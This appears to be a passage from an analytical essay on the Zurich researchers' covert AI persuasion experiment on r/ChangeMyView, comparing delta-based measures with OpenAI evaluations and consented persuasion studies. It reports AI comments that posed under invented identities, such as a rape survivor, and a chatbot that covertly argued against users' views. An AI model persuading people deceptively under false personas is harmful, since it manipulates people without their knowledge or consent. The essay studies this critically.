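Researchers have long treated deltas as a measure of persuasion. For *Winning Arguments* (2016), Tan, Niculae and colleagues collected more than 20,000 CMV discussions from January 2013 to August 2015. They chose the forum because the person whose view is being challenged decides which arguments earn a delta and has to explain how and why their view changed. No researcher prompts or pays them. Several people usually argue against the same post, so researchers can compare arguments made to the same person.

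There is some evidence that deltas depend on the arguments themselves and aren't awarded at random. Tan and colleagues paired similar replies to the same post, only one of which had earned a delta, and trained a program to identify which one. Using only the relationship between each reply's wording and the post's, the program was right 65.1% of the time on new discussions, compared with 50% for guessing.

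Reply order also affects a comment's chance of earning a delta. In threads with at least 10 challengers, the first two were three times as likely to earn one as the tenth. This gap is nearly as large as the advantage the Zurich researchers reported for their Community Aligned comments, so their unpublished adjustment for reply time is important. Replying early also helped first-time CMV commenters, so the gap cannot be entirely due to experienced users replying faster.

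Many later studies have used deltas, including *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023) and *ARGUS* (2026), a study of storytelling in arguments. But both took their data from Tan and colleagues' collection, as did *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026). Their use of deltas shows that the measure is convenient, but not that it matches what people privately believe.

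### What a delta leaves out

Suppose two OPs argue that cities should ban cars from their centres. One reads about a ban that ruined local shops, decides the idea is a mistake and awards a delta. The other awards a delta for the point that ambulances need an exemption, but still supports the rest of the ban. If they had rated their support from 0 to 100, the first might have dropped from 90 to 20 and the second from 90 to 88. The persuasive rate counts both as successes. A third OP who dropped from 90 to 60 but awarded no delta would count as a failure.

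Freeborn and colleagues distinguish full reversals, modifications of a view and mere concessions. They call the delta "an idiosyncratic, binary signal" and think it misses many smaller changes. Both deltas in the Zurich draft's example thread are closer to concessions than reversals. Original posters have to explain their deltas, so the researchers could have sorted the 70 or so deltas in their sample by how much each person had changed their mind. They reported only whether a comment earned a delta.

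Because a delta is a yes-or-no measure, the AI's "three to six times" advantage also partly reflects how rarely people on CMV award deltas. Suppose comments vary in persuasiveness along a bell curve, and an OP awards a delta when a comment passes some threshold. The human rate of 2.7% and the Generic rate of 16.8% would then mean that the average AI comment was about one standard deviation more persuasive than the average human comment. If OPs gave deltas to 30% of human comments instead, the same difference would give the AI a rate of about 67%. The AI's advantage would fall from sixfold to about twofold with the same comments.

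OPs also award deltas in public, on a forum that values open-mindedness. Freeborn and colleagues used a language model to label the persuasive strategies in replies from about 3,000 discussions. Replies that made concessions or showed empathy were more likely to succeed, while those that challenged the OP's assumptions were less likely. Concessions may persuade people, but OPs may also be more willing to reward someone who has been gracious. The second explanation is a particular concern for the Zurich experiment because the AI invented identities. It would be awkward to tell someone who said he was a rape survivor, in public, that his story had made no difference, so some OPs may have awarded a delta partly out of sympathy.

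It is also unclear whose deltas the Zurich researchers counted, because their draft defines success as a comment receiving a delta but does not specify who had to give it. Tan and colleagues counted only deltas from the OP. If the Zurich researchers also counted deltas from other readers, their success rate would mix the OP's response with those of an unknown number of other people.

Alpert and Adams (2025) suggest in the Pursuit commentary that many posters were AI systems. If so, the absolute delta rates would be weaker evidence of persuasion, because a delta from a bot does not record a person changing their mind.

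CMV's posters are unusually willing to listen. According to the forum, they "accept that they may be wrong or want help changing their view". This need not bias the comparison between AI and human commenters, since both addressed such people. But a rate of 17% or 18% among people who had asked for counter-arguments is weak evidence of how often AI would persuade people who had not.

### Was a secret field experiment necessary?

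The Zurich researchers complained, including in *Can AI Change Your View?*, that earlier experiments were too artificial. This complaint is reasonable, and others share it. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain raised similar concerns about a study in which chatbots discussed elections with voters. The participants had volunteered and knew they were talking to a chatbot in an experiment, and its researchers did not measure how anyone voted. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, adds that persuading people may be easier than getting their attention. Paid experiments mostly remove the difficulty of getting attention.

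The CMV Mod Team cited an OpenAI study as a more ethical alternative. In that study, human evaluators compared replies by OpenAI's models with replies that people had written on the forum. The system card for OpenAI's o1 model, a safety report from December 2024, describes the resulting score as the probability that evaluators will find an AI reply more persuasive than a randomly chosen human one. OpenAI treated this probability as a rough percentile.

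The scores rose quickly. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users*, GPT-3.5 from 2022 scored at the 38th percentile, o1-mini at the 77th and o1 in the high 80s. The o1 system card puts GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1-mini and o1 all at roughly the 80th to 90th percentile. OpenAI counted a model as clearly superhuman only above the 95th. It concluded that o1 was about as persuasive as human writers but did not outperform the best of them, and rated its persuasion risk "Medium". These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

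GPT-4o was also one of the three models behind the Generic comments, which the Zurich researchers placed at the 98.7th percentile of users. This percentile can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, because OpenAI compared individual replies, while the Zurich researchers compared the AI's average success rate with each user's. If individual comments were compared by whether they earned a delta, most pairs would tie, because most AI and human comments on CMV earn none. With each tie counted as half a win, Generic comments would score only about 57% against random human comments.

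The moderators were right that researchers can study AI persuasion without deceiving a forum. But OpenAI's evaluators judged replies to somebody else's opinion, and a person may reject an argument against their own belief that they would find strong if it were aimed at someone else's. Despite its faults, the Zurich experiment observed people responding to arguments against views they had chosen to defend.

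### Studies that measure opinions

Researchers can also recruit people, record their opinions and have an AI argue against those opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports tests of this kind on more than 42,000 people in the UK, using 19 language models and several hundred political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

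Simon reports that the AI moved opinion by about 10 points relative to the control group and that conversations were 41% to 52% more effective than single written messages. Models that included more facts were more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to a participant's attitudes and demographics made little difference. Argyle and colleagues (2025) also found no evidence that personalized messages were much more persuasive than a single generic one.

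Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) found more support for personalization in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. According to Jaidka and Ahmed's summary of the trial, people changed their opinions more after debating a personalized AI than after debating a human, and the AI's advantage shrank without personalization. Personalization may therefore help in some debates, but the two other studies make a large general effect less likely. The Zurich data cannot settle the question, because Personalization and Generic differed by only about two deltas.

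The most informative comparison with skilled humans is the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, now titled *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. It covers nearly 19,000 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the tests on political opinions, participants rated their agreement with one of 10 policy positions, talked to either an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to an AI or a person. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

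| Human persuaders | Human effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople selected through a tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Coached debaters against an AI held to human speed and length | 9.7 | 0.0 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the positions they expected to argue best, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before a second attempt, 43 of them spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching may have helped a little, but the one-point improvement was not statistically significant.

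These results support the Zurich researchers' claim that AI can out-persuade people, but they show a smaller advantage. The AI moved opinion about 2.7 times as far as random laypeople did, and about 1.5 times as far as elite debaters. The study's nearest equivalent to a delta is the share of participants who began opposed to a position and ended up supporting it. That share was 48% with the AI and 24% to 34% with the human groups, a ratio of 1.4 to 2, compared with 3.3 to 6.7 in the Zurich experiment. The difference could come from the forum's high threshold for a delta, the lack of effort in many forum comments, or the problems with the Zurich baseline.

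The AI's speed and message length help to explain its lead. Without restrictions, it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the coached debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write and respond at roughly the debaters' pace, the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its advantage over them disappeared. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders they compared, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did, so the AI's advantage may not depend on its claims being true.

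This makes effort a more plausible explanation for part of the Zurich result. The Zurich comments, with a median of 226 words, were closer in length to the unrestricted AI's messages than to the debaters'. However, people on CMV do not have to reply while someone waits, so a motivated commenter can spend an evening on one post and make as many points as an AI. The AI's advantage on the forum could be much smaller against such people than against ordinary users.

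Hackenburg and colleagues also measured behaviour, by letting participants donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional canvasser. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. These donations are better evidence than a delta that people acted on what they had heard, although giving under a pound is a fairly small commitment.

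The effects faded considerably. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they could no longer detect an effect on a new donation decision. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. A delta may therefore stay in the forum's records long after the change of mind behind it has faded.

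### Covert persuasion over eight weeks

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to covert influence. They randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

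Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The one overt conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the threat to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a persuasive conversation.

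This partly supports the Zurich researchers' argument for realism, because a more natural setting produced a very different result. But it also weakens their case for experimenting on forum users without their knowledge. Velez and colleagues studied covert persuasion with recruited participants, and Hackenburg and colleagues obtained informed consent while still concealing whether participants were talking to a human or an AI. Neither approach removes every effect of being in a study, but both avoid much of the artificiality the Zurich researchers objected to.

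Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's success at persuasion in studies has not carried over to the real world. The Zurich experiment is a partial counterexample, since its comments earned deltas on a real forum. But CMV is a rare place where people invite strangers to change their minds, so the experiment avoided the difficulty of getting people's attention, which limits persuasion elsewhere.

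### Why none of these studies repeats the Zurich experiment

The overt conversation in Velez and colleagues' study may be the closest match to the Zurich experiment. Original posters on CMV expected commenters to try to change their minds, but the researchers hid from them that an AI had written the comment. In the eight-week experiment, by contrast, people were using a chatbot for other purposes and did not know that it was trying to influence them. The 1-point result therefore does not contradict the Zurich rates.

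Evidence on disclosure suggests this difference matters. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested warnings about persuasion on 60 UK policy issues. Telling participants that a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect on every issue, by an estimated two points or more. Labels identifying a message as AI-written seem to matter less. Hackenburg and colleagues note that earlier research had not found that these labels make messages less persuasive.

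If that also holds on CMV, labelled AI comments might have earned deltas at a similar rate, and the researchers may have overestimated how much their study depended on secrecy. But CMV's users object to AI comments on principle, so a label could matter more there than in a paid survey. A label would also have made the invented identities, such as a domestic violence shelter worker, useless because readers would have known they were false.

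In the opinion experiments, researchers chose the issues and participants talked to one partner for several minutes. On CMV, people chose their own topics, and the AI usually wrote one comment that competed with replies from others. The 2026 study also included newer models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, alongside GPT-4o. A closer replication would randomly assign posts on a similar forum to AI or motivated human commenters and ask the posters to rate their views privately before and after the discussion, and again some months later.
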